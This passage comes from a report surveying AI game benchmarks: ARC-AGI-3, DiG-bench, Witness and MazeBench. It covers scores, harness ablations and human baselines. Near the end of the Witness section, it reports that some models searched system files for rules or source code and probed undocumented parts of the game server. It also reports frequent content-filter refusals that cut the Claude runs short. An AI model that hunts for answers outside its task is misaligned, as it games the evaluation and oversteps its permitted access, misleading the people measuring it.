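The coding harness is the better comparison because it shows what the models could do with ordinary tools. Switching to it from the basic harness raised every configuration's score by at least 25 points, and Schema added another 34 to 41. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games in June. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models could already understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use that ability. That seems right for the public games, but they report no score for the harder semi-private set, so it is less clear how well the method would do there.

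### Which parts of Schema matter

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took Schema apart. They ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and changed one part at a time:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
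| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Each of the ten games is worth ten points, so the differences between the middle three rows are too small to rank them. The 20-point loss in the last row is harder to dismiss, and the game records show how it happened. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in this version came after a wrong prediction that should have stopped the plan. In the second level of ls20, for example, the agent assumed the refuelling stations were reusable and took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction.

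The other cases show more ordinary kinds of waste. In the fifth level of cn04, the player has to join the connectors of several pieces without overlapping them, and one of the pieces grows. The agent with prose notes kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and took 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program listed the arrangements that would fit and took 279.

In ar25, the agent without the history check revised its program to identify which piece was active. The change improved its predictions on the current level, but the share of past moves that the program got right fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

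The agent also needed search to plan efficiently once it knew the rules. When the version without search reached the fifth level of ls20, its program had predicted all 252 earlier moves correctly. But the agent had to work out for itself how to meet a moving marker on limited energy, and it took 233 actions, compared with 65 for full Schema.

### Other harnesses and the offline competition

Others had scored this high on the public games before Zeng and colleagues. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three harnesses from July 2026 with self-reported scores of 99% or more. One of them, Sergey Rodionov's baseline1, had a coding agent build and check a world model in Python, and reached 99.0% for $400.

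The same list includes less successful attempts. DreamTeam, from May, also built an executable world model, with six agents sharing the work. It scored 38.1% and cost $18,000. That month the foundation tried OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution, and got 5.2%. Some of the improvement between May and July is probably due to better models, but the list doesn't show which models each harness used.

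By September a model could build much of this machinery without a harness that required it. In a setup called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what it saw. In the official tests, where Astra had only its notes, it invented a shorthand instead. One of its plans for s5i5, a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts.

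The yearly competition is a harder test of method because entrants' systems must run offline on limited hardware and can't call a frontier model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Frieder describes a highly placed entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, with nine hours on one graphics card. The team used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and fitted it on the card by removing some of its parts and storing most of the rest at three bits per number. Each agent tried a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saved confirmed rules, ideas it had ruled out, and reusable scripts in files that remained available when its conversation grew too long. The team did not train the model on the test games.

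The winning score is higher than Astra's 62.7% or GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness. The games were different, and entrants could give their agents files and code, so the higher score doesn't mean a compressed open model plays better. It does show that good record-keeping can make up for a large gap in ability.

### Models still below ten percent

Many smaller models continue to score very low in the foundation's own tests, including some that do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists these results from September to November 2026:

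| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |

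Inkling 2 Small scores two points below Sonnet 5.5 on the static puzzles and 70 points below it on the games. Being good at inferring a rule from fixed examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will do well when it has to find its own examples. Differences in harness may account for part of the gap, but the list doesn't record which one each model used.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that people would remain more action-efficient than AI. The foundation had thought that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person.

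The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Brute-force search programs still waste actions, but once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The Schema experiments fit this description. In the Schema coding harness, Fable 5 won 14 of the 25 public games (56%) and had an RHAE of 58.7%. Sol at maximum effort won 60% and had an RHAE of 62.3%. Win rate and RHAE would be this close if the models played most games either at about the human pace or hardly at all.

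This also helps explain why scores rose so abruptly. The later levels count for most of the score and depend on the earlier ones, so a model that half understands a game gets almost nothing. A modest improvement in working out rules, or in remembering them, can then raise a score from near zero to near the maximum.

RHAE may overstate Astra's lead over people because it ignores thinking time. The people in San Francisco tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and could often save time by trying a move instead of reasoning about it, so some of their extra actions may have been sensible. People also cost less per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

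Harnesses that run code raise a further problem, because a program can try thousands of routes before making a move. With Schema, Fable 5 used 57% as many actions as the human players over the 183 public levels. The humans had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so that figure describes the model and its tools together. Astra did about as well in the adapter without running code, so its result is more impressive.

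Because of the cap on level scores, RHAE can no longer measure improvement of this kind.

### After saturation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation agrees that Astra has met the standard it set, and calls the model a step change in what frontier AI can do. But when the benchmark launched, the foundation said that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games are small and follow fixed rules. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. The foundation says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

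Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, took a similar view the day after the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed the model's use of symbolic world models, which he had urged the field to adopt for nearly a decade. He wrote that the key question is how robust that ability is, and that the answer is still unknown. He expected Astra to run into many problems on open-ended tasks and to do best where answers can be verified.

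Models whose training data end after the benchmark's release may also have practiced on the public games or on imitations of them. Models with earlier cutoffs have reached at most 30% in the basic harness, according to Zeng and colleagues. The semi-private games share few mechanics with the public ones, which limits how much practice could help, but a model could still pick up general habits, such as testing each key in turn. The foundation didn't examine this possibility in its analysis of Astra.

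For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is looking at how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build better ones. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

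## DiG-bench: text games whose rules must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 shows its games as pictures, so a model can fail by misreading the screen as well as by misunderstanding the rules. Battleday and colleagues built DiG-bench, short for "Discovery in Games", to avoid the first problem. It presents the state of each game as a short string of text, the kind of input language models handle best, so most of the remaining difficulty should come from working out the rules.

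To test how much visual presentation matters, the researchers rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored about 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. It took a mean of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were 24 and 23 respectively.

This suggests that perception accounts for a good deal of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty, but other things changed too. ARC-AGI-3's public games are easier than its semi-private ones, and some of the spatial logic was lost in the translation. Gemini could also carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, which the official ARC-AGI-3 harness didn't allow at the time. The researchers counted a game as beaten if any of Gemini's runs beat it.

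### How a game works

Most game states fit on one line of letters, digits and punctuation, and each action is a single character. Most games offer fewer than ten actions, though the number ranges from 2 to 34, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 469*, an AI newsletter. An action's effect can change during a game.

A game has between one and 16 levels. The player knows how many levels, lives and steps there are, but not what completes a level. The player loses a life by running out of steps or reaching certain states, and loses the game when no lives are left.

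Experts wrote all 70 games by hand and gave them very different rules, so solving one gives a player little help with the next. In P-8, lilies grow only where roses have died. In P-9, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals. P-13 is based on the logic puzzle about knights, who tell the truth, and knaves, who lie, but its knaves become truthful when the knights outnumber them.

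Many games have a creative mode, which the player enters and leaves by typing a slash. It is a sandbox with the same or similar rules, where steps don't count towards the level's limit. It usually starts from a different position, so the player can't find a solution there and copy it into the level.

P-21 shows what creative mode is for. On the second level, the player learns to build a bridge by activating a letter n. On the third level, the bridge is too short to cross a barrier three characters wide. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a tilde triples the bridge's length. By then the real level has reached a dead end, so the player has to wait for the steps to run out and start again. On the second attempt, the player carries the tilde to the barrier and gets across.

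### Finding a rule in twelve queries

In P-3, the player makes strings from the letters a, b, c and d and asks whether each one satisfies a hidden rule. These practice queries don't use up lives. The player must then classify eight new strings and loses a life for each wrong answer.

Zeng and colleagues give the full record of GPT-6 Astra's play on the third level. The model played in their Schema harness, so it wrote each theory as a program.

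| Theory at the time | Strings tried | Answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | Yes | The rule may involve a |
| The string ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba | All no | ba ends in a, so the theory is wrong |
| The string starts and ends with a | aa, aba, ac | All yes | ac ends in c, so the theory is wrong |
| The string has more a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | Yes, no, yes | All three answers fit |

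The last three queries were good tests because each could have refuted the theory. The string baa has the same letters as aba in a different order, abba has an extra b, and cad puts the a between two other letters. Astra then got all eight quiz questions right. If it had stopped at "starts and ends with a", it would have misjudged dca, bdcaaa and acd.

A perfect quiz score doesn't prove that the player has found the exact rule. If the rule also required that no letter appear more often than "a", it would still fit all twelve practice answers and all eight quiz answers. The string "acc" would distinguish the two rules, but Astra never tried a string of that kind, and the quiz didn't include one.

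In this run, Astra cleared all eight levels of P-3 and lost one life. In three runs without Schema, at the same medium reasoning effort, it stopped at the third, fourth and fifth levels.

### Why extra steps cost nothing

Astra's last three queries didn't change its theory, so they would count as waste under a score based on action efficiency. Battleday and colleagues wanted to encourage this sort of play. They were interested in whether a player can set up an informative situation even when it is off the path to the goal, so they don't penalize exploration within the step limit.

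The drawback is that a win on the last life with one step to spare counts as much as a flawless one. This may not hide much of a gap between people and models. On the levels both beat, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Gemini lost most of the games, so these were probably the easier levels, and the comparison is little help in judging the hard ones.

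### The results of August 2026

The researchers tested eight models on all 70 games between 13 May and 11 August 2026. Their basic harness sends the model the current state, accepts one action and repeats. It keeps the model's private reasoning where the provider allows it, so it is closer to ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness than to the Standard one.

| Model | Games won, all tiers | Games won, tiers 6–7 |
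|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 71.4% | 40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 25.7% | 10% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 22.9% | 0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 0% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 15.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.4% | 0% |

Tiers 6 and 7 contain 20 games. Opus 5 won eight of them and GPT-5.5 won two. Nine of the games were won by at least one of the eight models, and the other 11 by none. Clark puts Opus 5's win rate in tier 7 alone at 20%.

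The zeros in the last column are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the games. They assigned tiers by how hard the games were for AI, so a game that models kept losing would end up near the top. A score of 0% there doesn't show that the games are especially hard for people, or that a model is very bad at finding rules. Kimi K3, for example, won no games in the top two tiers but nearly a quarter of the games overall.

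Some models also lost games because they ran out of time or money. The researchers capped most runs at $200 or 12 hours and counted any run that reached a cap as a loss. Six of Kimi K3's runs reached a cap, as did four of Gemini's, three of GPT-5.5's and one of Opus 5's. Even if Kimi K3 had won all six, its overall score would have risen by at most about nine points, leaving it far behind Opus 5.

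### What the human players showed

The human reference means only that at least one person beat each game on a first attempt, meaning the player had never taken a step in that game before. It isn't an average, and the researchers don't report how many people tried a game and failed.

The researchers found players through puzzle-solving communities, academics and their own networks. The players had the same information as the models, plus advice to take their time and use pen and paper. Some played a single game for more than an hour without a break, and one said they were still working on the puzzles over dinner.

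Clark contrasts the 20% win rate in tier 7 with the claim that "individual humans were able to get 100% on the tests". This claim goes further than the evidence, since the researchers don't report that any one person beat all 70 games, or even all of tier 7.

### Telling a model the rules

A model could lose these games even if it knew the rules, because it might plan badly or lose track of a long history. To test this, Battleday and colleagues reran Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same conditions but added a short description of each game's rules. The description explained how the game worked and what counted as winning, but didn't include strategies or sequences of moves.

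When given the rules, Gemini won 69 games, up from 18. Eighteen games is a larger share than the 16.7% in the table because here the researchers counted a game as won if any run won it. In the game it still lost, Gemini cleared seven of eight levels with the rules and two without them. It also almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect if it had been using the mode to look for the rules.

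Gemini won nearly every game when it was given a description of the rules, so poor planning was evidently not the main cause of its losses. This is good evidence that DiG-bench measures the ability to discover rules.

The test doesn't isolate inferring a rule from evidence, though, because a player who has the rules also saves the steps and lives that experiments would use and has a shorter history to keep track of. The researchers noticed that Gemini seemed to play worse as its context grew, so some of the 51 extra wins may have come from shorter games. They also tested only one model, and a stronger one might win more games and lose the rest for other reasons.

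### Why most harnesses made little difference

On ARC-AGI-3, a better harness could raise a model's score by tens of points. Battleday and colleagues looked for a similar effect on the 20 games of tiers 6 and 7, using general-purpose agent software that let models run code and manage their own files.

Three of the models had also played in the basic harness, so their results can be compared directly. Kimi K3, in its maker's coding harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in PRO-LONG, had won none of these games in the basic harness and did no better with the extra tools. The third model, Opus 5, ran in Prime Agent, a self-improving harness that updates its own prompts, memories and skills as it works (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Prime Agent*). Prime Agent had recently scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on DiG-bench Opus 5 did no better with it than in the basic harness.

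The researchers also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They didn't test either model in the basic harness, so those runs can't show what the tools added. The $200 limit stopped five of Fable 5's runs.

The length of the games probably explains much of this. Much of the gain from better harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 came from restoring lost moves and reasoning. Most DiG-bench games fit entirely inside a model's context, and the basic harness already keeps the reasoning. The oldest moves dropped out in only 6.1% of runs. A harness that mainly improves memory therefore has little left to fix, and being able to save files won't necessarily help a model think of the right experiment.

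### GPT-6 Astra on the public games

In September 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the 21 public games, with and without Schema. They ran each combination three times. The table gives the number of games won in the run they feature, with the mean of all three runs in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 (8.7) | 19 (19.3) |
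| High | 16 (15.0) | 20 (19.7) |
| Maximum | 19 (18.0) | 21 (20.3) |

With the basic harness at maximum effort, Astra won about 90% of the public games in its featured run. With Schema, it won all of them in one of three runs, and the mean of 20.3 implies that it fell short in the other two.

Schema helped Astra most at medium effort, the lowest level, where it more than doubled the average number of wins. In the featured runs at that level, it cut the number of lives lost from 96 to 34. At maximum effort, it added only about two wins. One likely reason is that Schema prompts checks that Astra would otherwise make only at higher effort. Across the three effort levels, Schema cost about $3.40 per cleared level, compared with $4.00 in the basic harness.

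These results weaken the August conclusion that harnesses help little with discovery, at least for a harness built around testing rules. They don't show that Schema is better than Prime Agent, because the two tests used different models and mostly different games.

The public games are a better guide to the private ones on DiG-bench than on ARC-AGI-3. Three come from each tier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about the same share of both sets. Astra's training data end in April 2026, four months before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the public games. But with only 21 games, one win or loss changes the score by almost five percentage points.

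In mid-August, Clark guessed that AI would reach human parity on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. If parity means winning every game, Astra with Schema reached it on the public set a month later, in one run. Across three runs at each of three effort levels, it won 161 of 162 attempts in tiers 1 to 6, but only 17 of 27 in tier 7, the hardest. In the basic harness, Astra won 5 of 27 attempts in tier 7.

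## Witness: twenty levels of unfamiliar rules

Most DiG-bench games fit on one line of text, which leaves little room for shapes or routes across a board. Witness has a two-dimensional board but still presents it to the model as text. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player draws a path from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. The paper's subtitle lists "discovery, deciphering, and epiphany", but only discovery has a clear meaning in the tests, where it refers to working out the rules by interacting with the puzzle.

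The idea comes from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game set on an abandoned island. The game has more than 500 puzzles, most of them mazes on electronic panels, according to its entry in the Adventure Game Database. The game gives no instructions, so players learn what the symbols mean through trial, logic and observation.

### Drawing a path under a hidden rule

The player has six actions: four moves, submit and reset. The prompt explains submit and reset, but the player has to find out which action moves in which direction. If a submitted path breaks a rule, the board highlights the cells where the rule was broken, and the path goes back to the start. Different wrong paths can therefore reveal different things about the rule.

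Some of the public games reuse rules from *The Witness*, which Abel, Bosboom and colleagues set out in *Who witnesses The Witness?* (2018). In one rule, the path divides the board into regions, and no region may contain squares of two colours. An invented game with that rule might begin with a board of two rows of two cells, where the path runs along the lines around the cells from the bottom-left corner to the top-right.

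| Level | Squares on the board | Path submitted | Result | What the player can now believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left column black, right column white | Up, up, right, right | Rejected | Reaching the goal isn't enough |
| 1 | The same | Up, right, right, up | Rejected | Crossing the middle isn't enough either |
| 1 | The same | Right, up, up, right | Accepted | The path must separate left from right, or black from white |
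| 2 | Top-left white, the rest black | Right, up, up, right | Rejected | Left and right don't matter |
| 2 | The same | Up, right, up, right | Accepted | The path must separate the colours |
| 3 | Top-left black, bottom-right white, the rest empty | Right, up, up, right | Accepted | Empty cells can go with either colour |

The player used 15 actions on the first level, including submissions, where five would have sufficed. The second level rules out a theory that had worked on the first. Ning and colleagues build their generated games on this principle. For each rule, their software lists plausible wrong theories, and for each theory the game includes at least one level whose solution refutes it.

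The private test games have 20 levels each. The first four introduce the rules on small boards, and the fifth tests whether the player has learned them. The other 15 have larger boards, where more of the difficulty is in finding a path that obeys rules the player already knows. Finding such a path can be hard. Abel and colleagues proved that the coloured-squares puzzle is NP-complete with just two colours, so no known method solves every board quickly as boards get larger.

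Some games also hide information that the player needs. In Bastion Leagues, for example, the player must first discover how to make hints appear and then use them to plan a path.

### Making the games by machine

People designed every game in ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench by hand, whereas Witness uses AI agents and programs to turn a short description of a rule into a finished game. The agents write two separate versions of the rule, and the software compares them on test boards until they agree. The software then checks that the rule excludes some otherwise valid paths and differs from the rules already in the collection.

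The software rejected 97% of candidate levels, mostly because random play could solve them or because they had too many solutions. A language model also played each game without seeing the rules, to check that a player could work them out. The researchers dropped five of 42 candidate rules, most often because models couldn't learn them. This filtering makes impossible games less likely, but it may also have removed some of the games on which models would have done worst.

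The collection has 17 private test games, eight public games for validation and 22 public games for training. The test games use none of the rules from the training games, and the researchers can replace the test games if they leak.

### What a run looks like

Ning and colleagues tested 18 models between 29 July and 17 September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Each model played each of the 17 private games five times, for 85 runs. Each game has 20 levels, which makes 1,700 "level slots" per model.

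On each turn, the harness shows the model the board, a short record of its recent attempts and a list of up to 15 rules the model has written for itself. The model can edit the list and plan up to 16 actions, but it can't run code. If it offers no plan, the harness makes a random move, which counts against the model like any other action.

A run ends when the model uses 300 actions on a level without solving it, or makes 1,000 requests in the game. The model can't skip levels, so if it fails level 3, it also gets no credit for the remaining 17.

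Each request is a newly assembled prompt, so the model seems to keep its list of rules but not its private reasoning. The harness resembles ARC Prize's Standard harness in this respect, and losing earlier reasoning may have held GPT-6 Astra back here, as it seems to have done on ARC-AGI-3. Ning and colleagues didn't test this effect separately.

### Two scores from the same run

Witness uses the RHAE formula from ARC-AGI-3, including the heavier weights for later levels. The headline score covers only the first five levels of each game, and a second score covers all 20.

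The headline score and the whole-game score can differ widely. The level numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 15, while those from 1 to 20 add up to 210. An agent that solves the first five levels at the human pace and then fails the sixth scores 100 on the headline measure but 7.1 (15/210 as a percentage) over the whole game.

The human reference comes from members of the research team who hadn't seen the rules. For each level, it is the mean number of actions in their successful plays, counting failed submissions and resets. The acknowledgements list three people who played and recorded the games, so the group may have been very small. At least one person beat every level in the validation and test games, but Ning and colleagues don't report how often people failed, so there is no human success rate to compare with a model's 24% of levels solved or 2.4% of runs finished.

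The reference is also fairly generous on the early levels, where people were still finding the rules. When the researchers removed the limits on the score, GPT-6 Astra Pro's result for the first five levels rose from 29.8 to 224.1. The model failed most of the games early on but solved some levels in far fewer actions than people had taken. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions exaggerates the effect, since a level solved in a fifth of the human number of actions counts as much as 25 levels solved in the human number.

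### The results in four units

The table shows 11 of the 18 models. Both RHAE scores are out of 100.

| Model | RHAE, first 5 levels | RHAE, all 20 levels | Levels solved, of 1,700 | Runs finished, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 (24%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 (24%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 12.8 | 399 (23%) | 10 (11.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 (23%) | 10 (11.8%) |
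| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 249 (15%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 3.4 | 262 (15%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 203 (12%) | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.9 | 1.6 | 240 (14%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.1 | 0.5 | 132 (8%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 0.5 | 112 (7%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 44 (3%) | 0 |

Whether a model is below ten percent depends on the measure. On the headline measure, nine of the 18 models score below ten, and the same nine solve fewer than 10% of the levels. Sixteen models, all but the two GPT-6 Astra models, score below ten over all 20 levels and finish fewer than 10% of their runs. These 16 include Fable 5, which ranks first on the headline measure.

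Models can't skip levels, which lowers the share of levels they solve. Fable 5 finished two of its 85 runs, and each of the other 83 ended at a level it couldn't solve. It solved 414 of the 497 levels it reached, or 83%. A player with an 83% chance of solving each level would clear 20 in a row about 2.6% of the time, close to Fable 5's completion rate of 2.4%.

GPT-6 Astra solved about the same share of the levels it reached, 84%. If its failures had been spread evenly, it would have finished two or three runs, but it finished ten. It seems to have either stopped early in a game or finished it, much as the best models did on ARC-AGI-3. A few easy games could also produce this pattern, since winning two games five times each would account for all ten finished runs.

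The ranking of the top four models on the headline measure isn't very reliable. Most models ran at their highest reasoning setting, but Opus 5 was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens per request, so it might have scored higher under the same conditions as the rest.

### Giving the rules away

Like Battleday and colleagues, Ning and colleagues tested models that no longer had to find the rules. They wrote a "rule card" for each of the eight public validation games, explaining how it works and what counts as winning. As a control, they wrote a text of the same length with general advice on testing ideas. Both texts also included the direction of each movement action. The models played only the first five levels, with their private reasoning switched off.

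| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on Witness games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

When given the rules, Astra and Opus 5 cleared all five levels in all of their 40 runs. This suggests that finding the rules had been nearly their only difficulty on small boards. The experiment doesn't show how well they would do on the later levels, where planning is harder. The validation games also seem easier than the test games. Half of them combine rules from *The Witness*, which models may have read about during training.

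The rules hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with 27 billion parameters. Ning and colleagues then trained it on the 22 training games by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each level it solved and penalizing it slightly for each request. After ten rounds, it cleared all five levels in 31 of 40 runs when it had the rules, up from six before training. Without the rules, the number of such runs rose from five to seven. Training seems to have improved the model's ability to apply rules more than its ability to find them.

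Training on games of this kind carried over somewhat to unfamiliar rules, though the trained model still scored below ten percent. On the private test games, the version that did best in validation scored 5.4 on the headline measure, up from 2.1 before training, and solved 122 levels instead of 67. Both scores are lower than the model's 6.4 in the main results because here it played without private reasoning. The same training did not improve Qwen3.5-9B.

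### Taking help away and adding code

The researchers also ran four models on the private games under different harnesses. One version replaced the text board with the raw 64×64 grid. A minimal version, closer to the basic ARC-AGI-3 setup, also removed the list of rules and other support. The last harness was Prime Agent, which Battleday and colleagues had tried on DiG-bench. *Prime Agent* describes a Python session that stays open throughout a task, where a model can save data and programs and reuse them later.

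| Harness | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness harness | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Raw grid instead of text | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal harness | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prime Agent | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

Opus 5 scored as well with the raw grid as with text, while the other three models' scores fell by at least half with the grid. For those three, difficulty reading the board can account for much of a low score on a grid game. Kimi K3's score on the same games ranges from zero to 48, depending on the harness.

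Prime Agent more than doubled Opus 5's score, although it had made no difference to that model on the hardest DiG-bench games. Path puzzles probably suit code better. A program can list the possible paths and check each one against a rule, or submit them until one works. The first level of the invented game has 12 possible paths, and submitting all of them would take 76 actions, well within the limit of 300.

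To measure this, Ning and colleagues rescored the Prime Agent runs in two ways. The first gave no credit for levels solved without the model's involvement, such as when a script from an earlier level kept running and solved the next one. It also excluded levels on which a single piece of code submitted at least three wrong paths. Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 55.3 and Opus 4.8's from 59.9 to 37.2. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B each lost only about 12% of their scores, so brute force and unattended play account for a minority of the gain.

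The second rescoring also excluded levels where code had worked out the winning moves, even if the model wrote that code. This left Opus 5 with 4.4, Opus 4.8 with 0.1, Kimi K3 with 9.2 and Qwen3.8-27B with 5.9.

Under both rescorings, the first excluded level in a run also excludes every level after it, so the 4.4 doesn't mean that code found about 94% of Opus 5's winning moves. If code found the path on level 1 and the model then solved levels 2 to 5 without help, the run would score zero. Ning and colleagues chose this strict rule because a program or a discovery from one level can help with the next. They conclude that most of the credited levels involved code that searched for or generated solutions, but they don't report a count.

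The second rescoring is also weak evidence about who found the rules. On the validation games, Opus 5 could solve the early levels without code once it knew the rules, so it probably didn't need a program just to find a path on a small board. Code may have helped it more by letting it check possible rules against paths the game had accepted or rejected. Ning and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it would fit the gains Zeng and colleagues got from having models write the rules as programs. Prime Agent also changed how the models kept records, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code. The results for the two Claude models are less certain because Claude's content filter refused so often that the researchers stopped after two runs per game.

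Some models used the same tools to look for the answers outside the game. They searched system files for the rules or the source code and sent requests to undocumented parts of the game server. None found anything useful, and the researchers didn't deduct points for trying.

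## MazeBench and BuilderBench: puzzles that need long exploration

MazeBench, which Jonathan and David Pappas released in July 2026, has no levels. The player can leave a puzzle unsolved, explore elsewhere, and return thousands of actions later with a better idea. A Witness player, by contrast, sees one board at a time and must solve it before moving on.

### A world of 256 rooms

The rooms form a 16-by-16 grid, and each room is a grid of 16 by 16 positions. A room's name gives its column and row, so IxG is in column I and row G. The scenery includes forests, icy mountains, palaces and city walls. To reach the 100 gems, the player has to work out how pushable blocks, lifts, bridges, springs, carpets and ice behave, and then use that knowledge in distant rooms.

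The agent has eleven actions, including moving, turning the camera, undoing a move, resetting a room and returning to a room it has already visited. Undo and reset make most experiments easy to reverse. Keeping track of a huge world while seeing only one room at a time is harder.

The game has three-dimensional graphics and also an ASCII track, which draws the current room in text characters. All the model scores below come from the ASCII track, so they don't measure how well a model would read the graphics.

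*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) also uses the name "MazeBench", but for a different benchmark made up of maze pictures from 5×5 to 20×20 cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 92% of those mazes but found no gems in the Pappas world.

### The leaderboard in September 2026

Zeng and colleagues reproduce the official leaderboard as of 14 September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. It separates runs in which the model could execute Python code from runs in which it couldn't.

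| Model | Gems, with Python | Rooms, with Python | Gems, no Python | Rooms, no Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 113 | 14.0% | 103 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1% | 67 | 1.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.0% | 62 | 1.3% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.7% | 43 | 1.4% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.1% | 33 | 2.0% | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 12 | 0% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.3% | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 5 | 0% | 1 |
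| Grok 4.6 | 1.1% | 6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 2 | 0% | 1 |

Four more models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) have results only without Python, and none found a gem. Six of 11 models scored below ten percent with Python, compared with 13 of 14 without it (all but Astra).

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the number of gems available varied from 71 to 100 between runs. Any score from 1.0% to 1.4% means a single gem, and Sol's 17.1% is probably 13 gems out of 76. The table also doesn't give the length of each run, and shorter runs leave less time to find gems.

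The zero scores are weak evidence about long exploration, because the weaker models got stuck before the size of the world could become a problem. Nine models scored zero without Python, even though there are easy gems near the start, and none of them saw more than four rooms. In the longest run that Zeng and colleagues describe, Astra picked up its first gem after 100 actions and its sixth after 1,116.

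Python helped Sol, which went from four rooms to 67, far more than Astra, which went from 103 to 113. Code lets a model store maps and search for routes. Astra could evidently do much of this without code, as it could on ARC-AGI-3, although it found nine more gems with Python.

### Two long runs by GPT-6 Astra

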